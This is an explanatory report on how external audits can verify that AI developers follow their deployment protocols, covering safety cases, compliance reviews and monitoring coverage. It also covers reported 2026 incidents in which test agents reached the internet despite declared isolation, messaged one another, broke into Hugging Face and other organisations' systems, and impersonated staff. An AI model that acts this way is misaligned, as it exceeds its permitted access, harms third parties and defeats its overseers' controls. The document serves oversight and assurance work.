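# Verifying through regular external audits that an AI deployment protocol is followed

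## Deployment protocols, safety cases and audits

A deployment protocol is the written conditions under which a developer says it will run an AI system, either for customers or inside its own company. The conditions usually cover who may use the system, what records the company keeps, who or what monitors the system, and which steps need human approval. A developer that cannot show that a model is harmless may still argue that the model will do no serious harm while it runs under these conditions. That argument depends on what staff and software do every day inside the company, where outsiders can see very little. One way to check is an external audit, in which an independent body gets access to confidential records and staff, assesses whether the company follows its protocol, and states a conclusion that others can use.

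Take an invented company that lets an AI coding agent work on the company's own software. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that does more than answer questions: it opens files, writes and runs code, and carries on through many steps with little supervision. One stretch of work on one task is a session. The company's protocol has five conditions:

1. The company logs every action the agent takes.
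2. A monitor, here a second AI model, reads every session and flags anything that looks like sabotage or theft of data.
3. A human approves each action on a fixed list before the agent carries it out. The list includes releasing code into the live product, changing access permissions and sending data outside the company's network.
4. A member of staff reviews every flagged session within 24 hours.
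5. Only the approved version of the model runs as the agent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also use agents in-house. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, covered such agents in a pilot assessment, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Adherence means that the company actually follows the protocol, and a deviation is any instance where it does not. Deviations can happen without bad intent. For example, the logging service may drop records during an outage, or an engineer in a hurry may switch the agent to a newer model because it writes better code.

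### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally meant obeying rules about product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise, and the argument has to be about outcomes rather than just list good practices.

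Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their illustrative sketch, a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The arguments are claims that together imply that the developer has met the objective, and the evidence supports those claims. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds.

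For the coding agent, the company's main claim might be that the agent, working under the protocol, does not pose an unacceptable risk of sabotage or data theft. The company could argue that to do serious harm, the agent would have to take a listed action, which a human would refuse, or do damage through unlisted actions, which the monitor would flag and a reviewer would catch before the damage spread. Its evidence might be a test in which engineers planted 100 harmful sessions among ordinary ones and the monitor flagged 96. The five conditions belong to the scope of the safety case. Buhl and colleagues also put safeguards there, and their sketch includes an AI assistant that monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. A safety case with that scope does not support any conclusion about an agent that runs without its monitor.

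The 96 flags from the test support the company's claim only if somebody also explains why the planted sessions resemble what the agent might really attempt, why four misses in a hundred are tolerable, and why a wait of up to 24 hours between flag and review leaves time to prevent harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case for leaving out this kind of argument. Its writers placed evidence directly under a claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

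Feakins and colleagues also criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on the decision to deploy. In established safety engineering, the safety case accompanies a system from early development to decommissioning, and the field uses the term "paper safety" for a case that serves only to justify a decision. The warning applies with some force to deployment protocols, because on launch day a company can describe only what it intends to do.

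Safety cases have been in use for a long time, but there is little empirical evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues report this lack of evidence, and also that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Critics in the older industries worry about false assurance, since an adequate case is hard to write and review.

### How a safety framework differs

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. It covers all of the company's most advanced models, whereas a safety case concerns one system in one setting. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components. The company identifies how its systems could lead to catastrophe, tests for the capabilities that would make this possible, commits to safeguards for each level of capability, and sets up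 governance to hold itself to the policy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had a published framework as of May 2025.

The invented company's framework might contain a general commitment to monitor any internal use of a model above a capability threshold. The protocol turns that commitment into five conditions for one agent. The safety case is the argument that the agent is acceptably safe under those conditions.

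A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still have no safety case. Buhl and colleagues accept that a developer may base its case on the framework, for instance by showing that it has put the promised safeguards in place. But they hold that the developer must also explain why following the framework avoids unacceptable risk. Otherwise it has shown only that it follows the framework, which might not be enough to avoid that risk.

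### Capability, adequacy and adherence

Outside assessors may ask three questions about a system like the coding agent: what the model can do (capability), whether the protocol would keep risk acceptably low if the company followed it (adequacy), and whether the company is following it (adherence). Any combination of answers is possible.

Suppose that evaluators find no dangerous capabilities in the approved model, and that safety engineers judge the five conditions sufficient. If flagged sessions then wait four days for a reviewer during a busy month, the deployment fails on adherence. The findings on capability and adequacy remain accurate, since neither covered the review queue. A breach of the fifth condition would be worse. If a team switches the agent to an unapproved version, the capability finding is undermined too, because the tests were run on a different model from the one in use.

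Suppose the company's records are in order and the model has again shown no dangerous capabilities, but the list of actions needing approval omits the deletion of stored data. A model too weak to plan sabotage can still delete a database by mistake. The monitor may flag the session and a reviewer may read it within the day, as the protocol requires, but the data will already be gone. An auditor who tests only adherence would find no deviation, because the flaw is in the protocol itself.

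In the remaining combination, the evaluators find that the model can write a working attack on the company's network, but the protocol is strong enough to contain such a model and the company follows it. The deployment may still be acceptable, but the developer can no longer make what the literature calls an inability argument, the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The safety case must instead rely entirely on the developer's safeguards, so the protocol has to be both adequate and followed. Adherence matters far more for this model than for one that could do little damage unmonitored.

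Alaga and colleagues draw much the same distinction in their rubric for grading frameworks. Under "effectiveness" they ask whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company adhered to it, and under "adherence" whether the company will adhere. Another category covers whether third parties can give assurance on both points. The adherence category is partly a forecast, because it includes how hard the commitments are to meet and whether the people who implement them have the power to do so. These are sensible questions about a policy before there is any record of conduct. Once the coding agent has run for six months, an auditor with access to the logs can count late reviews instead of estimating how likely they are.

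Much public scrutiny covers only the written policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, assesses the frameworks from outside to identify gaps and encourage companies to close them. Such work addresses whether a framework is adequate, so a company could earn a high grade for one that its engineers ignore.

### Who checks, and who relies on the result

Terms such as "audit" and "assurance" have no settled meanings. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a compliance audit assesses whether AI systems adhere to laws, regulations and organisational policies, while safety and security audits assess resilience to misuse and attack. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that examines both technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective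 and punitive. Because usage varies, it helps to ask what the assessor compared with what, and to whom the assessor reported.

A **model evaluation** measures what a model does under test. Outside evaluators often run one before release, and the developers are the first to use the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites pre-release testing by the British and American government AI safety institutes, which found problems that developers then addressed. Customers and researchers also rely on evaluations, usually through the reports that companies publish with a new model. The danger is reading too much into the results. The paper calls it an "abstraction error" to examine one part in isolation and draw conclusions about the whole. For example, an evaluator who queries the coding agent from outside may learn whether it can hide a flaw in a program, but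 won't learn whether anyone read Tuesday's flags.

**Internal audit** examines a company's own governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines criteria as specifications of the desired state, and a finding as a gap between the criteria and the condition the auditor observes. For example, if the protocol requires review within 24 hours and the records show a review after 40 hours, the delay is a finding.

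In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Most of the coding-agent protocol, including logging, monitoring and access control, is part of the systems around the model. Gomez and colleagues expect audit conclusions about these systems to stay valid longer than conclusions about a model, because models and the techniques for attacking them change faster.

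Internal audit mainly serves the board and senior management. Internal auditors should in principle have unrestricted access to company information, which few outsiders will ever get. Outsiders may still distrust their findings, even when the work is careful. A company may hire an outside firm to run its entire internal audit function, but that firm still reports to the company's board, and its work is still internal audit.

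In a **compliance review**, an outside party checks whether a company follows its own policy. Homewood and colleagues choose "review" over "audit" because reviews typically concern voluntary standards, while compliance audits typically concern legal duties and tend to be more formal and give more assurance. They also separate compliance from adequacy. A reviewer of the invented company would take the 24-hour limit as given and check whether staff meet it. Customers, governments, the public and rival developers may use the result. Some rival developers define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released, so they have reason to want proof that those competitors keep their promises.

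Such a review is also useful to people inside the company. Homewood and colleagues describe a knowledge gap between those who implement a framework and nearly everyone else, including directors, senior managers and employees on other projects. The head of the invented company probably does not know how long flagged sessions waited last month. Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not shared with upper management, although fear of retaliation can keep them quiet.

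An **external audit** is an examination by an independent outside body that uses non-public information and ends in a stated conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify an AI company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For the coding agent, those claims include the claim that the company follows its protocol. An external audit can therefore assess whether the protocol is adequate as well as whether the company follows it, and a reader needs to know which of the two a favourable conclusion covers. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence the conclusion deserves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist.

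The people who most need an external audit are those who bear some of the risk but cannot inspect the company themselves, such as investors, insurers, policymakers and business customers. An insurer asked to cover damage by the coding agent would not normally see the session logs, and might not be able to interpret them if it did. It could still set a price or refuse cover based on the findings of an auditor who had read the logs and had nothing to gain from a favourable answer.

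## Why a safety argument needs evidence that the protocol is followed

To set a price for covering the coding agent, an insurer needs a rough idea of how likely the agent is to cause serious harm over the coming year. The company's safety case supplies only part of the answer, because it covers only an agent that works under the five conditions. At most it establishes the chance of harm given that the company follows its protocol. The overall chance also depends on how likely the company is to follow it, and on how much worse things get if it does not:

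P(harm) = P(harm | followed) × P(followed) + P(harm | not followed) × P(not followed)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula is a standard rule of probability and requires no special assumptions about AI.

As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of serious harm is 0.1% if the company follows the protocol and 10% if it does not, and there is a 5% chance that it does not. The first half of the formula is then 0.095% and the second half is 0.5%. The total is 0.595%, nearly six times the 0.1% that the safety case supports, and 84% of it comes from the possibility that the company does not follow the protocol.

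Suppose the company can make only one improvement. A better monitor that halves the risk when the protocol is followed, from 0.1% to 0.05%, lowers the total risk to 0.5475%. Halving the chance of non-adherence instead, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers it to 0.3475%. Even a protocol that carried no risk when followed would leave a total risk of 0.5% if the chance of non-adherence stayed at 5%.

This ranking depends on the numbers. With the same two harm figures, once the chance of non-adherence drops below about 1%, the protocol's own weaknesses account for most of the risk, and the money is better spent on the monitor. Non-adherence also matters less when the model is less capable. If the agent had only a 0.2% chance of doing serious harm without any protocol, a 5% chance of non-adherence would contribute just 0.01 percentage points of risk.

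From outside the company, the insurer has little basis for choosing 5% over 1% or 20%. Depending on that choice, the total could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.1%. Evidence about what the company does every day would narrow that range, while more testing of the monitor would barely change it.

### Adherence by degrees

The formula treats adherence as all or nothing. In practice, a company is more likely to follow its protocol in most sessions but not all, or to follow it in March and not in June.

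Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions a month and the monitor reads 9,800 of them, so the company can truthfully report 98% coverage. In 100 of the 10,000 sessions, the agent can change access permissions, which makes those sessions far more dangerous than the rest. If the 200 unread sessions are a random selection, about two of the dangerous ones go unread. But if the unread sessions all come from one infrastructure team that does all the permissions work and reaches the agent by a route that bypasses the monitor, then all 100 dangerous sessions go unread with the same 98% coverage.

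Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it said in August it had considered the highest-risk work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that monitoring covered "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage. The company did not run its monitors on a set of cybersecurity evaluations, for which it had also switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Those evaluations led to the year's most serious known incident. By OpenAI's account, leaving them unmonitored was a choice about coverage and broke no rule, so the flaw was in the protocol's adequacy, but the effect on risk was the same as if staff had skipped the monitoring.

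A coverage figure is also only as accurate as the session count it is based on. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that checking whether a deployment follows a safety case is difficult, because the checker has to know of and monitor all inference, meaning every running copy of the model. Even a flawless log of 10,000 sessions doesn't show that the protocol was followed if an engineer has started another copy somewhere else.

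Compliance can also drift over time. Suppose the company updates the software around the agent every week, and each update has a 1% chance of silently disabling one of the five conditions. If nobody checks, the chance that at least one condition has failed is 23% after six months and 41% after a year. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI traced accidental security gaps to human error, several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks, and staff who alter a system without realising that it matters for security. Major model releases also come roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, so an approval given in January may be for a model that is no longer used by summer.

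Small gaps matter more when agents look for them, and capable agents run many thousands of times on hard tasks do. OpenAI concluded from its own incident that a group of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured environment. In the formula, this persistence raises P(harm | not followed), so even a brief lapse adds significant risk.

### How protocols lapse

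Much of this can happen without bad faith. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how it happened in the company's own training work. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, faster than its systems could vet them. It also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. The cause was a set of misconfigurations amid code that had grown messy over time. In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults.

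Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and that flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. This matters for the coding agent at the invented company, because a reviewer who mistakenly approves a real attack after ten minutes has still met the 24-hour limit.

Deadlines are another common cause. Irregular is an Israeli security company that tests models for the large developers. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reported that Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, blamed human error and time pressure for a string of incidents in the company's tests, where someone had not set up the isolation as intended.

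Unrecorded changes cause problems later, when somebody tries to find out what happened. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the same incidents, raises the case of a testing firm that discovers a faulty configuration after three months. The firm could tell a customer whether its tests had passed through that configuration only if it had recorded which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed. Likewise, if an engineer at the invented company detaches the monitor for an afternoon and leaves no record, the company and an auditor may never learn which sessions the monitor did not read.

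If a developer breaks the protocol in bad faith, the reason is most likely commercial pressure. For example, a rival might release a better model while a backlog of flagged sessions is holding up a launch, and a manager might decide that the 24-hour rule can wait until next month. Gomez and colleagues list competition among the forces that speed up deployment and reduce investment in safety. Scher and Thiergart argue that states in a treaty should verify each other's compliance rather than rely on goodwill, because a party may see an advantage in breaking the agreement. A developer gains in much the same way if it quietly drops an expensive safeguard while its competitors keep theirs.

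Some testimony suggests that the pressure is real. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He blamed their culture more than any specific rule. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to game a rule will always manage it. These are the judgements of a departing employee and a long-standing critic, and neither documents a particular breach. An insurer might still reasonably raise its estimate of the risk that a protocol isn't followed a little.

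A company can also avoid breaking its commitments by promising less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compares two of the company's policies. The older Preparedness Framework covers models used inside the company. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, applies largely to models deployed externally, and OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking it. The group also points out that the Preparedness Framework had gone 17 months without an update, although it provides for a review at least once a year. This does not prove a breach, because OpenAI promised only to review the text and "potentially" change it. OpenAI may have held the review and changed nothing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

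### Declared conditions that failed in 2026

The best-documented failures of 2026 come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer or its contractor asks a model to break into a simulated target. These tests differ from ordinary deployments, and the developers had deliberately removed some of the usual safeguards. But most of the tests had a plainly stated condition that the model could not reach the internet, when in fact it could.

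The agents at OpenAI were also meant to work in isolation from one another. An agent first messaged others on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet. Around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access and closed the gaps it knew of. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand that agents had been communicating with each other, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The agents were online again a day later. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

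Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, according to the technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July, after a new alert about activity on its systems. That was nine days after the intrusion began and almost eight weeks after OpenAI staff had first seen signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's report as an account of several warnings that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

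How much of this was non-adherence depends on how the protocol is defined. OpenAI had set up network restrictions, and the agents got past them through unknown software flaws. It could therefore have kept a promise to install restrictions while breaking a promise that the agents would have no internet access. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are different because the people who made them already had evidence of a problem. OpenAI has since said that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the claim is about the system in late August, and a company can detect an attack more easily when it already knows what the attack looked like.

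Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during testing. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments. The models therefore did not have to break out of the environments to get online. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found the incidents only on 23 and 24 July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 past test runs. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

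Anthropic's first scan had also overlooked a set of runs, which the company found in August while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. The runs included a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI also used Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had connected tests to the internet that should have been offline, and that a model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Meta and Google also reported incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg. SC Media noted that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying fault. Because the four companies share a contractor, an insurer should not treat their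 chances of following their protocols as independent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a different sort of failure. It deliberately gave agents internet access but meant them to attack only a simulated network. Its instructions listed several systems as off limits but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. In 19 cases, two of them involving an OpenAI model, agents took unauthorised actions outside the test. The written conditions were incomplete, so the failure was at least as much one of adequacy as of adherence. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That monitoring probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's cases, in which months passed, although a handful of incidents is too few to be sure.

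Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar events in October. During another firm's evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff, but they did not reach private data.

None of these cases gives a value for P(not followed). The three incidents that Anthropic first reported involved six of 141,006 runs, but those six are the runs in which a model attacked somebody. More runs than that probably had internet access when they should not have, since a model with an open connection may just do its task. The public knows only of failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose.

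### Whether internal assurance is enough

A developer might accept all of this and still see no need for outsiders, because a strong internal audit team could check adherence all year round. The 2026 cases give this view some support. OpenAI's own staff saw the first signs in May, and Anthropic's own search found most of its incidents, while two of the victims had noticed nothing. An outside auditor who visited once a year would probably have done worse.

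Outsiders also bring risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one well-known case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Reviews also take time from managers, lawyers and engineers, and part of that time doesn't shrink with the size of the developer, so the burden is heaviest for small developers.

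Internal auditors may well know more than external ones, but their report is weaker evidence for someone who cannot see how they reached it. The insurer in the earlier example starts with a 5% chance that the company does not follow its protocol. We assume that a company that does follow its protocol always gets a clean report. The insurer may suspect that a company that does not would still publish a clean internal report 90% of the time, since management controls the auditors' careers and decides what to release. A clean internal report should then lower the insurer's estimate of non-adherence only from 5% to about 4.5%, and the total risk from 0.595% to 0.548%. If an independent auditor would wrongly clear a non-adherent company only 20% of the time, a clean report from that auditor lowers the estimate to about 1%, and the total risk to 0.203%.

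Directors who read the same internal report may know that the auditors saw everything they asked for and that nobody pressured them. If so, the directors can trust the report as much as the insurer trusts the independent one. A competent internal audit can therefore be enough for a board and still be nearly worthless to an insurer.

The insurer's suspicion may also be fair. Gomez and colleagues, who favour internal audit, acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. OpenAI's arrangements show the same difficulty at board level. A safety committee of its nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, and the committee's chair testified in court that it had formally asked for delays twice. But the committee consists of part-time directors, all but one of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee, and Not For Private Gain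 found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings of May and June.

Candid companies also get things wrong when they report on themselves. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. After a fuller analysis it withdrew that reading, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic corrected itself publicly, but for several weeks outsiders had only the first version. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public therefore still depends largely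 on OpenAI for what happened in the weeks before.

An independent assessor is not necessarily competent. Irregular was an outside firm hired partly for its security expertise, yet the declared conditions failed in its own test environments. The two-in-ten figure for the independent auditor is also an assumption. An auditor who read the company's policies, interviewed a few managers and never opened a session log might clear a company that doesn't follow the protocol as often as the internal team would, and the insurer's estimate would return to about 4.5%.

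## Turning a written protocol into items an auditor can check

An auditor who opens the coding agent's session logs has to know what to look for. To check the 24-hour limit on reviewing flagged sessions, for example, somebody has to decide when the 24 hours begin and what counts as a review. Suppose the monitor raised 400 flags last quarter, and staff opened 392 of them within 24 hours but reached a decision on only 340 in that time. The company was late on 2% of its flags if opening the session counts as a review, and on 15% if only a decision counts. If nobody settles the definition until the figures are in, the company will prefer to count opening the session as a review.

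### Three ways to assess compliance

Homewood and colleagues compare three methods a reviewer could use to check whether a company follows its safety framework. These methods apply equally well to a deployment protocol.

Grading the protocol as written takes the least work, since nobody has to draft anything new. The reviewer marks each commitment as a pass or a fail, or on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. Readers can then match each grade to a published sentence. But two reviewers may grade the same vague sentence differently, and a grade alone gives the company little help in fixing the problem.

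A control framework takes more preparation. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the outcomes needed to meet each commitment, then identifies or designs specific measures, called controls, to secure them. The company puts the controls in place before the review. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls for each outcome and notes any deviations. In the paper's mock example, the outcome is that a safety case remains accurate after the model's release. Its five controls include naming two people to watch over the safety case, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

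Staff can follow a control more easily than a vague requirement, and finance and technology companies already use controls. But controls are expensive to write, especially if an outside firm drafts them, and they may need to change before the next review. Rigid controls can also make it harder for a company to respond to a new risk.

A process maturity framework grades how well developed each process is, usually on five levels. The company sets a target, often level three, which means it has fully defined the process and carries it out consistently. For example, a company that has committed to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities is at level one if it does little or no forecasting. It is at level five if its forecasts are consistently as good as those of the best human forecasters and the reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores.

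This method can handle complex processes that have no obvious yes-or-no test, but it is expensive to set up and maintain, and it may encourage long-term process improvement where a single fix would be enough. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when only one marks compliance. They suggest grading the text as a minimum, using a light set of controls for a more ambitious review, and using a detailed set for a comprehensive one.

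A control framework suits the coding agent best. An insurer could not tell from a "level three" rating for the review process how many flags waited too long. Grading the text would work better here than for most safety frameworks because the five conditions are already fairly specific, but the reviewer would still have to choose between 2% and 15%.

### From a commitment to a test

The first step is to extract the commitments, since one sentence can contain several. The second condition, for example, covers both reading every session and flagging the suspicious ones. An auditor can check the first by counting the sessions read. Flagging the right sessions depends on how good the monitor is, which is mostly a question of adequacy, but the auditor can confirm that the company is running the same monitor it tested.

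Next, the company writes down the outcome that each commitment must secure. For the 24-hour rule, the outcome is that somebody competent stops a harmful session before the damage spreads. The auditor will need this record to spot a control that operates as written but doesn't achieve its intended outcome.

The company then assigns each commitment at least one audit control with a named owner, and identifies the record that the control leaves. The best records come from the system itself. For example, a timestamp from the queue software is better evidence of when a decision was made than a time the reviewer types in afterwards.

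The last step before testing is to define what counts as a deviation. Missing records should count, since otherwise a company could improve its audit results by losing records. If the protocol lets the company suspend a condition in an emergency, such as an outage, it should state who can authorise the suspension and how long it can last. An unauthorised suspension should count as a deviation.

For the invented company, the result might look like this:

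| Commitment | Audit control and owner | Record | Test | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company logs every action the agent takes | The agent can act only through a gateway that writes a log entry first (platform team) | Gateway log | Pick sessions from the computing cluster's own job records and look for each one in the log | Any session or action without a log entry, including during an outage |
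| The monitor reads every session | A daily job matches sessions to monitor verdicts and reports gaps (security team) | Verdict with time and monitor version | Repeat the matching from the raw records | A session with no verdict, or with a verdict from an unapproved monitor |
| A human approves each listed action first | The release, permissions and network systems refuse an agent's request that has no approval (heads of those systems) | Approver's name, action and time | Start from changes in those systems and look for an earlier approval; attempt an unapproved action in a test account | A listed action with no earlier approval, or with an approval issued by software |
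| Staff review every flagged session within 24 hours | The queue alerts the duty manager when a flag is 20 hours old (duty manager) | Times of the flag and of the written decision | Recalculate the wait for every flag; reread some of the decisions | More than 24 hours from flag to written decision, or no decision |
| Only the approved model version runs | The launch system starts only model files on an approved list (head of deployment) | File identifier at each start; history of the list | Compare the identifiers with the list, and each change to the list with its approval | A session on an unlisted version, or an unapproved change to the list |

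The tests for logging and for human approval start from records kept outside the agent's own log, because an auditor reading only that log would not find sessions missing from it.

A company that writes its own table may choose controls it already passes. Before testing anything, the auditor should therefore compare the table with the protocol and check whether the company could satisfy every row and still break a promise. This table has one such gap, because a copy of the agent running on a rented machine would appear in neither the cluster's job records nor the gateway log.

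### Whether a control exists and whether it works

A control can be well designed and still fail in use, so independent accountants issue two types of SOC 2 report on a service company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

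Suppose that on 1 March an auditor examines the alert that goes to the duty manager when a flag is 20 hours old. The alert is set up correctly and works in a trial, so a report of the first type would be favourable. In May the duty manager leaves, and for five weeks the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads, and staff miss the deadline on 31 flags. Only an audit that covers May and June would find this.

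A control can also work reliably but be badly designed. If the alert were set for 30 hours, it could go off reliably all year and always come too late. That would be different from a flaw in the protocol itself, such as a 24-hour limit that leaves an attacker enough time to finish.

Some controls may not be used during the audit period. If the company approves no new model version between January and June, the auditor has no evidence from those months of whether its approval procedure works. The auditor should report this, since a reader would take a plain "pass" to mean the procedure had worked.

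For a safety case that relies on daily adherence, evidence of the second type matters far more. The yes-or-no column in the mock example from Homewood and colleagues could hide the difference. A "yes" beside the quarterly review of the threat model might mean that the company has scheduled the reviews, or that it held all four. Outsiders often can't find out which kind of evidence they have. For example, technology companies commonly advertise a SOC 2 report but show it only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

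### What vague wording does

None of these steps works if the auditor cannot tell what the company promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. An auditor can hardly show that a company broke a promise that it "may consider" something. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examined which actions OpenAI's policy demands and which it merely encourages or allows, and its title states the conclusion. Sorting a policy's sentences this way is a sensible first step in extracting commitments.

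A dispute in early 2026 concerned a single cell of a table in that policy. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. As a precaution, the company treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and the company's denial. Since January 2026 that law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

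The table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards in separate columns. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column includes protection against misalignment (a model causing harm on its own initiative) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The Midas Project therefore reads the table as meaning that OpenAI had to have these safeguards in place as soon as it treated the model as High.

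OpenAI relies on the risk column, where it wrote that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could undermine its control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI interprets the safeguards as a response to that combined risk, which would make them unnecessary for a model without long-range autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said this was the intended meaning.

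The stricter reading seems to fit the document somewhat better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That argument would have little use if the safeguards applied only to autonomous models. But the wording of a second table, under long-range autonomy, is ambiguous. It requires a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities", which could mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarised the disputed requirement much as the Midas Project does, but added "probably".

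Critics also objected to the timing. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and complained that OpenAI had neither admitted a departure from its plan nor changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before launch.

An auditor would have had trouble with either reading. On the stricter one, the auditor would have looked for a misalignment safeguards report dated before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI disclosed that for five months it had monitored internal use of its coding models only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for such a report. The auditor would probably have recorded a deviation, but OpenAI could have contested it because the framework gives no number for "large-scale" and describes its examples of safeguards as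 illustrative.

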